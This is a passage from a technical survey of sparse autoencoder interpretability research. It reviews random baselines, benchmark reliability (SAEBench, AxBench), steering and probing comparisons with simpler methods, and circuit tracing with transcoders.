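Repeatable latents with clear labels could still reflect the text rather than anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs on transformers with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in several versions:

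- the trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained token vectors kept;
- a control in which each token received a new random vector every time it occurred.

For each SAE, they labelled 100 random latents and scored the labels by fuzzing. In many settings, the scores for the random transformers were close to those for the trained one, while the control scored near chance. Reconstruction measures showed a similar pattern. The similarity was greatest in the larger models. In the smallest, the random versions scored noticeably lower, which agrees with what Bricken and colleagues found for a one-layer transformer.

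Here the SAEs are fully trained and only the language model is random, whereas the low-scoring random baseline of Paulo and colleagues used an untrained SAE.

A random transformer still passes on much of the information about its input. If each token has a consistent vector, the layers scramble it but can leave it recognisable, so an SAE can learn a latent for the token. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. Latents in the random transformers tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in the trained model responded to more varied tokens in later layers, as expected of latents for abstract concepts.

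The SAEs may have described the random transformers correctly, since those models do perform the simple computation of keeping tokens apart. But a high average score doesn't show that a dictionary has captured anything the model learned, because even a latent for the word "the" can have a perfect label.

### A synthetic test with 3,200 features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) combined a test on known features with random baselines for real models. They built the synthetic data from 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions. Each activation was a sum of about 20 of these directions with varying strengths, and the features were independent of each other. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so both settings matched the synthetic data.

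When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent. TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of the features. The researchers suggest that because TopK fixes the number of active latents, training has less room to settle on a different description.

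In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Rare features contribute little to the average error, so an SAE can miss most of them and still reconstruct well.

The researchers chose 32 features per dimension to match the size of real dictionaries, but this makes the synthetic test harder than it looks. If 20 features of strength 1 are active at random angles in 100 dimensions, readings along an inactive feature's direction have a standard deviation of √(20/100), or about 0.45. About 40 inactive features would then give readings above 1, the level of an active feature on its own, though only 20 features are active. In their experiments on Gemma 2 2B, the same ratio gives 73,728 latents in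 2,304 dimensions. With 160 active, the standard deviation would be 0.26, and only about five inactive features would give readings above 1. TopK's success shows that the synthetic problem is solvable, but the other designs' failures on it may exaggerate how badly they do on a language model.

The ranking of the designs isn't settled either. On the synthetic model from SynthSAEBench, Korznikov and colleagues again found that TopK directions matched the true features best and Matryoshka directions worst. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found that Matryoshka directions matched best on the same model. The two groups trained their SAEs with different settings and measured the match in different ways, either of which could explain the disagreement.

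### Partly random dictionaries

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three baselines that can learn only in part:

- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder directions keep their random starting values. Training can adjust each latent's threshold and the decoder, but not the direction that the latent looks for.
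- Soft-frozen decoder: the decoder directions can move, but after every training step the algorithm pulls back any that has fallen below a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value.

An observation during ordinary training prompted the soft-frozen version. After 5% of the steps, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its decoder directions had hardly changed. The researchers suspected that an SAE might do well mainly by making good use of nearly random directions.

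They trained all versions on 500 million tokens, using two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B. One of their tests, RAVEL, checks whether latents can be used to edit a single fact. Given "Paris", the method learns which latents to copy from "Tokyo" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still has its people speaking French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same. Another test trains a probe on the one or five latents that best indicate a concept, such as the language of a text. For BatchTopK SAEs in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160, the averages over three runs were:

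| Version | Explained variance | Probe on one latent | Probe on five latents | Editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Labels for the trained SAE's latents scored 0.90, and those for the best baseline scored 0.87. The researchers conclude that the usual tests aren't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment of SAEs.

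### How much the baselines learn

The close results (0.87 against 0.90 for labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing) use whichever baseline did best on each test. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on all of them. The soft-frozen decoder was best at editing and the frozen decoder at probing, but each lost ground on the other test. Guessing scores 0.5 on the probing test, so the frozen encoder, at 0.64, achieved only about 60% of the trained SAE's gain over chance.

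The frozen-decoder baseline can also learn some of what the tests measure. Label scores and probes depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and the encoder can still learn to detect a concept when the decoder is frozen. The frozen encoder is therefore the stricter control for these tests. It did much worse on labels, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

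The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. Let r be a latent's starting direction and f a feature's direction at right angles to it. The latent is allowed to move to

0.8 r + 0.6 f

which has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a strong resemblance. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of reaching a cosine of 1 with a given feature. That is correct, but it doesn't rule out learning much of the feature's direction.

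The paper's own results suggest that small movements matter. The SAE explained 43% of the variance when its directions were drawn uniformly at random and frozen. It explained 69% when each direction could move until its cosine similarity with its starting point fell to 0.95, which limits the learned part to 0.31 of the direction's length.

Some of the near-ties between trained and frozen SAEs reflect the tests more than the SAEs. On RAVEL, an edit that changes nothing scores 0.5, because it gets 0 for the intended fact and 1 for the others. In the later layer of Gemma 2 2B, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the frozen ones about 0.49. On Llama 3 8B, the trained ones scored 0.53. In both cases the trained SAEs barely beat an edit that changes nothing, so the test could hardly distinguish them from the frozen ones. Probing on one latent has a different weakness. It picks the best of more than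 73,000 latents, and among that many, some will track a concept by chance.

Trained SAEs did better overall. They explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and they were significantly better in 21 of 30 on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Three runs per version are too few to show that the versions are equal in the remaining comparisons. The baselines show that a new SAE design can score well on these tests even when much of its dictionary is still random.

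### SAEBench

Most of these tests come from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), the standard collection for comparing SAE designs. Besides reconstruction, label scores, probing, RAVEL and absorption, it includes three tests that remove latents:

- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained on biased examples, for instance ones in which every doctor is a man. It measures how much of the bias disappears when the latents most associated with gender are set to zero.
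- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a probe for each of several classes, such as professions. It removes the latents that matter most to one probe and checks whether the others still work.
- Unlearning suppresses latents connected with a subject and measures whether the model loses that knowledge but keeps the rest.

Researchers have used results on the benchmark to choose designs. Korznikov and colleagues studied BatchTopK and JumpReLU partly because of their leading scores on it, and Paulo and Belrose cite it for the finding that TopK and JumpReLU latents split more than ReLU latents. These comparisons depend on how reliable the tests are. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of them, including a newer version of the probing test that uses 113 datasets instead of 5.

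Chanin first ran each test five times on the same public SAE for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the test's random seed. Any difference between the scores was therefore noise. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs tested once each must differ by about 3.93s before the difference is reliable at the 95% level:

| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
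|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Label score | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Probe on one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 latents, the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the score. On single-latent probing, the trained SAE led the frozen-decoder baseline by 0.029, less than the 0.035 needed for a reliable difference between two single runs. Averaging over three runs reduces the noise, but Korznikov and colleagues also found that the gap was not significant, though a more precise test might have found a difference.

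Chanin also ran SCR and TPP repeatedly while SAEs were training. With 500 latents removed, scores on both tests fell as training went on, which would make an untrained SAE look better than a trained one. With 10 latents removed, the usual setting, SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs. Longer training could make some latents worse, so a falling score doesn't always mean the test is faulty. But on synthetic data with known features, worse SAEs got higher SCR scores when many latents were removed. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

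The other tests could distinguish very different designs but often not similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 measures showed a difference between variants that clearly exceeded chance. Four of those were reconstruction measures, and the others were RAVEL and two settings of the larger probing test. On several of the rest, including the original single-latent probe, a different variant scored best with each seed. Papers on SAE design often rely on comparisons of this size. Reconstruction error was the most consistent measure, but in the synthetic test of Korznikov and colleagues it gave almost no indication of whether an SAE had found the features.

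### Claims that survive the controls

A high average label score no longer supports the claim that a dictionary describes what a model has learned, because SAEs trained on random transformers can also get high scores. Individual latents can still support that claim. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the bridge in several languages and in pictures, whereas latents from random transformers typically responded to only one or a few tokens.

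Latents that recur across seeds also pass a test that nearly random directions would fail. Suppose two soft-frozen latents start from unrelated directions and both move as far as they can towards the same feature. Each reaches a cosine of 0.6 with the feature, so their cosine with each other is only 0.36. The shared latents in Paulo and Belrose had cosines of at least 0.7 with their counterparts. Training must have moved them from unrelated starting points to similar directions, so the activations contain some structure that recurs across runs. A random transformer can help to decide whether that structure comes from the model's learning or from the text.

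An intervention is stronger evidence when it changes fewer latents. RAVEL learns which of tens of thousands of latents to copy, and a large enough set of partly random directions can produce the desired edit. Templeton and colleagues changed one latent at a time and got effects that fitted each latent's label, which is harder to explain by random directions. A proper control would repeat these experiments with labelled latents from a frozen dictionary.

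The weakest claim is that a model lacks a concept because its dictionary has no latent for it. About a third of the latents in one Pythia dictionary had no match in eight others trained on the same data, and some of these unmatched latents had clear meanings. If a search for a deception latent finds nothing, a dictionary trained with another seed might still contain one.

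## Comparisons with simpler methods

An SAE's dictionary can beat every random baseline and still be less suitable for a task than a simpler method. A user can change what a model writes by changing the prompt, and a researcher can detect a concept in the model's activations by training an ordinary probe on a few hundred labelled examples. Both take far less compute than training an SAE, so an SAE is worth using only if it does these tasks better or does something the simpler methods can't.

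Researchers had made few comparisons between sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and simpler methods before 2025. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists the ones its writers knew of. SAE latents did better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) when labelled data was scarce. They did worse at removing a model's knowledge of biological weapons, and worse than single neurons at separating geographical facts. Each success, including the removal of unwanted cues through feature circuits, came from a detailed study of one example.

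### Steering through a latent

To steer a model through a latent, researchers edit the activation x at one layer, on every token, while the model runs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the version that Templeton and colleagues used:

1. Encode x to get the latents' values z, decode them to get the reconstruction x̂, and keep the error e = x − x̂.
2. Replace the chosen latent's value z_f with a new value α, and leave the other latents alone.
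3. Decode the edited values.
4. Add e back and pass the result on to the rest of the model.

Because the decoder is linear, everything except the chosen latent cancels out:

new activation = x + (α − z_f) d

Here d is the latent's decoder direction. If the latent has a value of 2 and the researcher sets it to 10, the procedure adds 8d to the activation. The SAE's reconstruction error does not change this, because step 4 adds back whatever the SAE missed. Steering through a latent therefore means adding a multiple of one vector, and a vector from any other source could replace d.

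The best-known demonstration is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic briefly offered to the public in May 2024. Anthropic turned up the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, and agarriga recalls in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* that the model talked about the bridge constantly. Templeton and colleagues had earlier set the same latent to ten times its highest recorded value, and when they asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge.

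Golden Gate Claude showed that amplifying a single direction can dominate a model's output without retraining. But a user could also ask the model to mention the bridge in every answer, and the demonstration didn't compare steering with prompting.

Steering strength has to be chosen carefully. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) steered a Gemma 2 model through a latent for hair as it continued the words "She saw". At low strength, nothing changed. At a well-chosen strength, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. At high strength, it repeated the word "hair" until the text ended.

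### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with more than ten other methods for steering models and detecting concepts. They used the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with Gemma Scope SAEs at two layers of each. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from the labels on Neuronpedia, so every concept tested was the label of an actual latent.

The methods that need training data used 144 examples per concept. For half of the examples, a language model included the concept in its answer to an instruction. The other half were Gemma's normal answers to other instructions. Each example cost less than $0.00006, so the data for one concept cost less than a cent.

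In the steering test, each method had to bring the concept into Gemma's answers to ordinary instructions. A language model scored every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The overall score is zero if any of the three scores is zero. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, but one that mentions the concept fluently and ignores the instruction gets zero. For the methods that steer with a vector, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths per concept, chose the best on half of the instructions and reported its score on the other half.

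The competitors included:

- prompting, in which a language model writes an instruction to include the concept and the researchers put it in front of the user's request;
- fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on the examples, here by methods such as LoRA and LoReFT that train only a small number of added weights;
- difference-in-means, which takes the average activation on examples with the concept and subtracts the average on examples without it;
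- ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, which trains one direction for detection and steering together.

The detection test used passages that the methods had not seen, some of which contained a related word in a different sense. Its measure is the AUC, the probability that a method gives a random passage with the concept a higher score than a random passage without it. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the averages over the four layers:

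| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE, latent with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, latent chosen with the examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | – | 0.914 |

Prompting steered the models best. On the larger model, it scored about 1.07, while SAEs scored between 0.14 and 0.19. Even subtracting one average from another gave a better steering vector than the SAE's decoder did.

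Much of the SAEs' failure at detection comes from the labels given to their latents. When Wu and colleagues ignored these labels and used the examples to find the latent that best separated the two classes, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary usually had a latent that tracked the concept, but it often wasn't the one labeled with that concept. Counting words worked just as well, which suggests that many of the passages were easy to tell apart. Choosing the latent this way did not improve steering.

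The ordinary probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. To see how this can happen, suppose an activation has two numbers, (s + n, n), where s is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't, and n is a large disturbance that affects both numbers equally. The best detector subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels n and leaves s, so its direction is (1, −1). The concept changes only the first number, so its direction is (1, 0), which difference-in-means finds. Adding (1, 0) to an activation without the concept produces one with it. Adding (1, −1) instead produces an activation whose two numbers differ by 2, which no real input produces. Jørgensen and Hansen cite the same distinction as a reason to treat a latent's decoder direction, rather than its encoder direction, as the feature it represents.

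Taking the concepts from the SAE's own labels helps the SAE by guaranteeing that every concept has a latent labelled with it, which an independent list wouldn't do. But if a label is wrong, the SAE steers with the wrong latent, while the other methods learn the right concept from the examples. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain at least part of the SAEs' scores, and add that Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas.

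### Choosing latents by what they do

Most labels describe when a latent is active, but for steering, its effect on the output matters more. Arad and colleagues scored the two separately. They multiplied each latent's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits, and took the 20 tokens that the direction raises most. A latent's input score is the share of its strongest activating tokens that appear among those 20. For the output score, they turned the latent up strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and computed

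(1 − r/V) p

where p is the probability of the best-placed of the 20 tokens, r is its rank among all tokens and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is how much this number rises when the latent is turned up. It takes a single run of the model and no labelled data.

Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in the first half of the model, and output scores were high in the last third. One latent in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an output score close to zero. Steering with it had no effect at moderate strength, and at high strength the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". The hair latent, in layer 22, had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81.

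Removing latents with low output scores made steering more successful on average, while removing the same number at random made no difference. Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated by Arad and colleagues, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
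| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They describe this as an improvement of two to three times, which brings SAEs close to methods trained on labelled examples. Selection explains only part of the gain, because their repeat of the test scored well above the published figures even before selection. At layer 31, this difference accounts for three-quarters of the total gain. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain it. The comparison also favours the SAE, because its score after selection covers only the concepts whose latents passed, while the other methods' scores cover all the concepts.

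Jørgensen and Hansen improved the latents' labels instead. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, whose users had tagged them with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and found the tag that this share best predicted. After dropping rare tags and latents with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches per forum. On several forums, steering Gemma 2 9B through these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but still below prompting.

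LoRA's score is older, though, and comes from the Neuronpedia concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts than on those, possibly because the tags are simpler, and LoRA might have too if Jørgensen and Hansen had rerun it. Their stronger evidence is the score for the concept alone. With Neuronpedia's labels, steering scored far below prompting on this measure, but with the new labels it scored nearly as high. Dropping the output score from the selection made little difference, so for well-matched latents the label alone predicted the effect fairly well. They also noticed answers that fully matched the label but got no credit for the concept from the AxBench judge, which would lower any method's scores.

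Both replies start from the latents and select concepts to match them. They show that a dictionary contains some latents that steer well, but someone who needs a particular concept may not find it among them. Splitting could be part of the difficulty, since the concept may be spread over several latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that taking the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to choose them for steering. Latents with directions similar to that of a probe for the concept steer about equally well, so adding these neighbours could help. But a researcher who has a probe already has labelled examples and could use them with one of the supervised steering methods.

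Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend steering through latents in products. They call it controlled damage to the model and value it mainly for checking whether a label is right. In AxBench, stronger steering with every vector method made models worse at following instructions.

### Probes on latents

SAEs seemed to have an advantage over ordinary probes in detecting concepts. An ordinary probe gives a weight to every dimension of the activation, so with few examples it can easily fit chance patterns in the training data. If an SAE's dictionary has a latent for the concept, a probe that uses only a handful of latents should be much less likely to overfit.

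Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers trained on SAE latents with classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a named athlete plays basketball and whether one sentence follows from another. They ran the tests on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main ones on Llama 3.1 8B. For each text, they encoded the activation at the last token with the SAE. They picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on those. They trained five kinds of classifier directly on the activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

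Anyone who tries many SAE probes and reports the best one will sometimes beat the baseline by luck. To avoid this, the researchers trained every classifier, picked the one that did best on separate validation data, and used only that one on the test data. If SAE probes are useful, adding them to the set of classifiers should raise the test score.

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, SAE probes won the selection on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder in four ways:

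- Scarce data: they cut the training set, down to as few as two examples.
- Imbalance: they varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- Label noise: they flipped up to half of the training labels.
- Shift: on eight tasks they tested the probes on a different kind of text from the training data, for example in another language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

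SAE probes did not improve average performance in any setting with scarce data or class imbalance, although they were selected for up to 40 tasks. Validation data would have been misleading under label noise and distribution shift, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe had no advantage under label noise and often did worse under distribution shift.

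One of the shifted tasks, detecting the phrase "living room" in a sentence, shows how a latent can fail when the language changes. A single latent did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC on French translations was 0.64. When the researchers tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent was less active on all of them than on the English, and it was not active on the French at all. Its label mentions living rooms but doesn't indicate that the latent depends on the language. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet works in several languages, but evidently not all latents do.

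Another handicap is that a probe on latents can't use anything the SAE fails to represent. The results fit this explanation, since SAE probes did better when the SAE had more latents and when it had a higher L0. Newer SAE designs improved the results at most slightly, and the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the disagreement. Anthropic used a single dataset, and SAE probes do win on some datasets. Anthropic also took each latent's highest value over the whole text and treated the baseline the same way, although the highest value of an activation's coordinate means little. On 60 of their datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes that pooled the whole text beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, compared with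 2.2% for SAE probes that used only the last token. When they let the baseline learn which tokens in the text to weight most, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, researchers who had wanted SAEs to outperform simpler methods write that promising results repeatedly misled them at first. The improvements disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline.

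The trial doesn't settle whether latents match the model's features. Kantamneni and colleagues note that even a dictionary of the true features might help a probe only a little, because ordinary probes already perform so well.

### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a similar result on a task closer to practical safety work. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Many harmful prompts include a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around the model's safety training. Because people keep inventing new jailbreaks, the team tested the probes on ones that were not in the training data. They had expected a probe on a few readable latents to handle new jailbreaks better than a probe on the full activation.

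The ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, and the SAE probes did worse. Because of this and parallel work, the Google DeepMind team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority "for the moment". Several of its members had developed Gated and JumpReLU SAEs and built Gemma Scope, so they had good reason to hope for a different outcome. Google DeepMind continued some SAE work and released Gemma Scope 2 that December.

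The two negative results on probing agree, but they are not fully independent because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. AxBench, from a separate group at Stanford, also found that ordinary probes outperformed SAEs at detection.

### Concepts that nobody has named

All of these trials began with a concept that the researchers had already named. Peng and others argued in 2025 that this is the wrong test, because SAEs are suited to discovering unknown concepts and not to acting on known ones. Once researchers have named a concept, they can collect examples of it, and a method trained on those examples has an advantage over a dictionary trained without them. They can't train a probe for a concept they don't know to look for. Wu and colleagues concede that researchers must know the concepts in advance to use supervised methods. Their own list of concepts came from an SAE,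 although the benchmark would work with any other list.

An SAE's faults also matter less when it is used for discovery. A monitor for dangerous requests fails if its latent misses cases, as latents affected by absorption do. A researcher looking for ideas only needs the latent to point to a pattern, and can then check the pattern without the SAE, so a misleading latent wastes only the time spent checking it.

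Kantamneni and colleagues report two cases that test this defence on real text data. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, a single latent separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.82. That latent is active mainly on full stops and other punctuation, so the researchers looked at how the texts end. They found that the ChatGPT texts more often end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A classifier trained on this dataset could therefore score well without learning anything about how people and machines write.

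The other case concerns CoLA, an established collection of English sentences that linguists have judged grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent in a dictionary of a million latents appeared to respond to ungrammatical text, but it was active on many sentences that CoLA labels grammatical. The researchers read some of these sentences and found that most were ungrammatical. They had three language models judge 1,000 CoLA sentences, and the models' majority verdict differed from CoLA's label on 25% of them.

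In both cases, however, an ordinary probe revealed the same problem. Logistic regression flagged the same kind of mislabelled sentences in CoLA. For the ChatGPT data, the researchers ran a trained probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it was also most active on punctuation. They did this after finding the problems with the SAE, so it is hard to know whether they would have noticed either one from the probe alone. On the CoLA sentences with wrong labels, the SAE latent was also right considerably more often than the ordinary probe.

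In both of these cases, every text has a label, which a probe needs. Pure discovery has no such labels, but an SAE can work without them. Even with labels, a probe finds only one direction. If ChatGPT's texts differed from people's in punctuation, length and tone, the probe would blend the three, while an SAE might have a latent for each. Kantamneni and colleagues mention this as a theoretical advantage of SAEs, and the latent labels already available on sites such as Neuronpedia as a practical one, but they tested neither. Differences between SAEs trained with different seeds also limit discovery, since one can miss a pattern that another contains.

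Critics can reply that supervised methods scale too. Wu and colleagues trained difference-in-means and ReFT-r1 directions for 16,000 concepts, the number of latents in a small SAE, at a lower cost. Supervised methods also allow a concept to be added at any time, whereas an SAE has to be retrained. Critics can also argue that the enthusiasm for SAEs in 2024 rested on demonstrations without baselines, and that researchers should have compared the methods before committing to one. For concepts that someone can name, the evidence supports the critics. The replies to AxBench narrowed the gap between SAEs and fine-tuning, but none matched prompting.

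agarriga reports hearing from researchers that SAEs don't work, and calls this an overcorrection. agarriga argues that fully understanding a model requires finding the concepts it uses, and that SAEs are the best attempt at that so far. This is mostly a case for continuing to improve SAEs, and agarriga admits that they had been no help in agarriga's own research, which was on small recurrent networks.

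The two sides partly judge SAEs by different goals. Barez and colleagues distinguish "pragmatic" interpretability research, which measures methods by their results on safety-related tasks, from "ambitious" research, which aims at a complete account of a model's mechanisms. Prompting is a strong competitor for the first goal but irrelevant to the second, because it controls the model without explaining it. Shi and colleagues likewise grade claims about features on a single scale, with a successful probe near the bottom and an explanation of the model's computation at the top.

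Circuit tracing is agarriga's main example of what SAEs can already do toward the more ambitious goal, and a dictionary can be useful for it even with large reconstruction errors.

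## How an attribution graph is built

Explaining how a model computes an answer requires connecting latents in one layer to latents in later layers. This is hard with SAEs because the MLPs between those latents have nonlinear neurons.

An SAE latent's effect on a latent after the MLP has no fixed size, because it typically passes through very many neurons whose responses depend on the rest of the activation. Suppose a latent for Polish surnames adds 3 to the input of a ReLU neuron. If the rest of the activation contributes 1, the latent raises the neuron's output from 1 to 4. If the rest contributes −1, the output rises only from 0 to 2, and if it contributes −5, the output stays at 0. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that an experiment on one prompt may therefore show that the surname latent switched on a later latent,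 but not whether English surnames would have done the same or whether Polish surnames always do.

### Estimating effects with gradients

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, left the MLPs in place and estimated how much each latent mattered on particular prompts. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M. Many of their prompts came in pairs, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", which need different verbs. They define a latent's effect on such a pair as

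m(first prompt, with the latent set to its value on the second) − m(first prompt)

where m is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is".

Running the model again for every latent would take too long. A faster method estimates each latent's effect by multiplying the slope of m with respect to the latent by the change in the latent's value. Two forward runs of the model and one backward run are enough to estimate the effects of all the latents. But a slope describes only small changes. If a ReLU neuron's input is −1 and the change adds 3, its output rises from 0 to 2, but the estimate is zero because the slope at −1 is zero. Averaging the slope over the whole change corrects this error. The slope is 0 for the first third of the change and 1 for the rest, so the estimate is 3 × ⅔ = 2. Marks and colleagues found that the simple estimate was too low in the earliest layers, so they averaged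 the slope over ten points.

Their SAEs failed to reconstruct 1 to 15% of the variance. The researchers kept the missing part of each activation in the circuit as a separate "error node", an idea later used in attribution graphs. On subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes reproduced most of the model's performance when all other nodes were set to their average values, while about 1,500 neurons reproduced only half. This comparison favours the SAEs, because an error node counts as one node but contains a whole vector. Without the error nodes for the residual stream, the model's performance collapsed.

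The same paper uses a circuit to remove an unwanted cue from a classifier. The researchers trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. Its circuit contained 67 latents. The researchers read the texts that activated each one, judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession, and set those to zero. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

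| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Profession, worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents set to zero | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Marks and colleagues chose the latents without labelled examples of male nurses or female professors, which most other methods for this task would need. They tried to do the same with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. But the test covers only one pair of professions in a very small model, and gender is an obvious bias to look for.

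### Replacing the MLP

Dunefsky and colleagues avoided the neurons altogether. Their transcoder has the same form as a basic SAE, but it reads an MLP's input x and learns to predict the MLP's output. If TC(x) is its prediction and zᵢ is the value of its latent i, training minimises

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

With transcoders in place of the MLPs, the only nonlinear step at each MLP is the latent's own ReLU. If latent i writes direction dᵢ and a latent j in a later layer reads direction eⱼ, then i contributes

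zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

to j's reading at the same token, leaving aside the paths through other latents and through attention. Only zᵢ depends on the prompt. The dot product is fixed once training ends, so it describes a connection that holds for any text. If it is 0.4, a surname latent with a value of 2 adds 0.8.

A researcher can also find which tokens would directly activate a latent, without running the model on any text, by multiplying the latent's encoder direction by the vector of every token in the vocabulary. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top five tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the latent responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones.

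Transcoder latents don't seem to be harder to read than SAE latents. In a blind test of 50 random latents of each kind from Pythia-410M, 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents showed a clear pattern. Of these readable latents, 6 from the transcoder and 16 from the SAE seemed to respond to a single token whatever the context.

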